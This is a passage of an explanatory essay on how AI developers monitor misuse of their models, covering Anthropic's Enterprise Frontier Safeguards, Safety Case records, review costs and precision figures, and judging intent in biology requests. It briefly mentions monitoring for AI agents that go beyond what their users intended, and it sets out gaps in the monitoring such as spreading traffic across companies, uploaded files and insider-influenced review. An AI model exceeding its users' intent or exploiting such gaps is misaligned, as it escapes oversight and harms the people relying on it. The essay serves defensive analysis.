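Sumers and colleagues found the reports on whole accounts highly reliable. They measured the precision and recall of the harm tiers against reviewers' decisions and used the results to improve the prompt, but their article does not give the figures. Apart from activity by known testers, the most harmful use they found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. This could mean that serious misuse was rare, that Claude refused most of it, or that the system missed it.

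### Monitoring conversations that the customer stores

A company can compare sessions only if it keeps them. AI developers had agreed to delete many business customers' prompts and replies immediately. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that some customers objected when Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it would keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. Anthropic's September 2026 announcement, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, says it made the change because sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks in different sessions and accounts, so examining each interaction once and then deleting it is not enough.

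Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is Anthropic's attempt to monitor these patterns without holding the data. It opened to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November 2026, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. The customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account and controls the encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of the traffic. They look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities and for signs that someone has stolen a customer's credentials. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that they also look for AI agents that go beyond what their users intended.

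A thief who uses an employee's stolen credentials to ask for help with a database may write the same prompt as the employee would. The sign of theft could be a change in the account's usual activity, which can be detected only by looking beyond a single prompt.

When the system detects a possible problem, it creates a record called a Safety Case. Abdullahi says this record contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, within seven days if the customer uses Anthropic's own platform. Anthropic also receives an alert and some data about the monitoring, but cannot access the prompts and replies.

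This arrangement leaves the decision to people who know more about the circumstances. A bank's security team can find out whether an employee was supposed to be testing the bank's defences, which Anthropic's staff might be unable to tell from the transcript. Anthropic also says that some customers must follow rules about who may see certain information, such as privileged legal material. But Anthropic cannot check the customer's decision by reading the transcript. If the person responsible for the misuse also influences the review, the customer may dismiss a genuine case.

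The protection also has gaps. An operation that uses several companies' accounts leaves only part of its traffic in each company's storage. Abdullahi lists kinds of data that the beta does not cover, including uploaded files, batch processing results and session data from agents that Anthropic hosts. If the decisive evidence is in an uploaded file, the monitoring may cover only a harmless request to process it.

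According to Exame, the product documentation says the stored safety records are encrypted in a format that the customer's own staff cannot read directly. If so, the identifiers in a Safety Case would be of little use to a team without some other access to the conversations, such as its own logs. Anthropic's September announcement gives no recall or false positive rate, so customers cannot tell from it how many cases to expect or how many attacks the system would miss.

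### The cost of review

Most flags can turn out to be legitimate work even when the whole session is available to examine. The data company Snowflake reported that it confirmed 21 of 610 flagged sessions and found that 561 were authorised work, with the remaining 28 in neither group. If only the 21 count as correct flags, precision was 3.4%. At ten minutes per session, reviewing all 610 would take about 102 hours, or nearly five hours for each confirmed case.

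The large number of authorised sessions suggests that the judge lacks information. Permission for a security test may be recorded in a contract or a manager's email, while the session contains only the test. A closer reading of the session will still show behaviour that resembles an attack. Giving the judge a list of approved projects could remove many of these false alarms, but an attacker who knew the name of an approved project could then claim to be working on it.

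These figures cannot establish recall, because they cover only flagged sessions. To estimate how many harmful sessions the monitoring missed, reviewers would have to read a random sample of the unflagged sessions. When harm is rare, that sample has to be very large.

A 2026 review of Anthropic contractors' chats flagged 1,197 transcripts, and staff found no clearly concerning misuse in those they read. How reassuring this is depends on how many they read and how they chose them. If they had read 100 at random, and 3% of the flagged transcripts (about 36) were concerning, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none. If they started with the most suspicious transcripts, the result would be more reassuring about the rest, provided the ranking was good.

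### When the context does not settle intent

Some policies depend on why a person wants an output, and even a complete record may not show the reason. In September 2026, Anthropic described cases involving biology in which its investigators could not always establish the users' intent. The investigators had more than a single reply to work with, so a lack of text does not fully explain the difficulty.

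Harmful outputs are hard to identify in biology because legitimate research and preparation for harm can involve the same knowledge. A person's other conversations may help, for example by showing a long, consistent research project. But a careful attacker could present a similar history, and an honest amateur might have none. Suppose 1% of the accounts being judged belong to people planning harm, and those accounts are twice as likely as legitimate ones to contain a certain piece of evidence. By Bayes' rule, an account containing that evidence has only about a 2% chance of belonging to someone planning harm.

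A company can refuse to give the most dangerous information to anyone, whatever their intent. A judge can apply this rule without guessing at motives, but the company then also refuses researchers who have a good reason to ask. Alternatively, the company can ask users to prove their identity and place of work before answering. That adds information from outside the conversation, though an employee of a genuine laboratory can still have harmful intentions.
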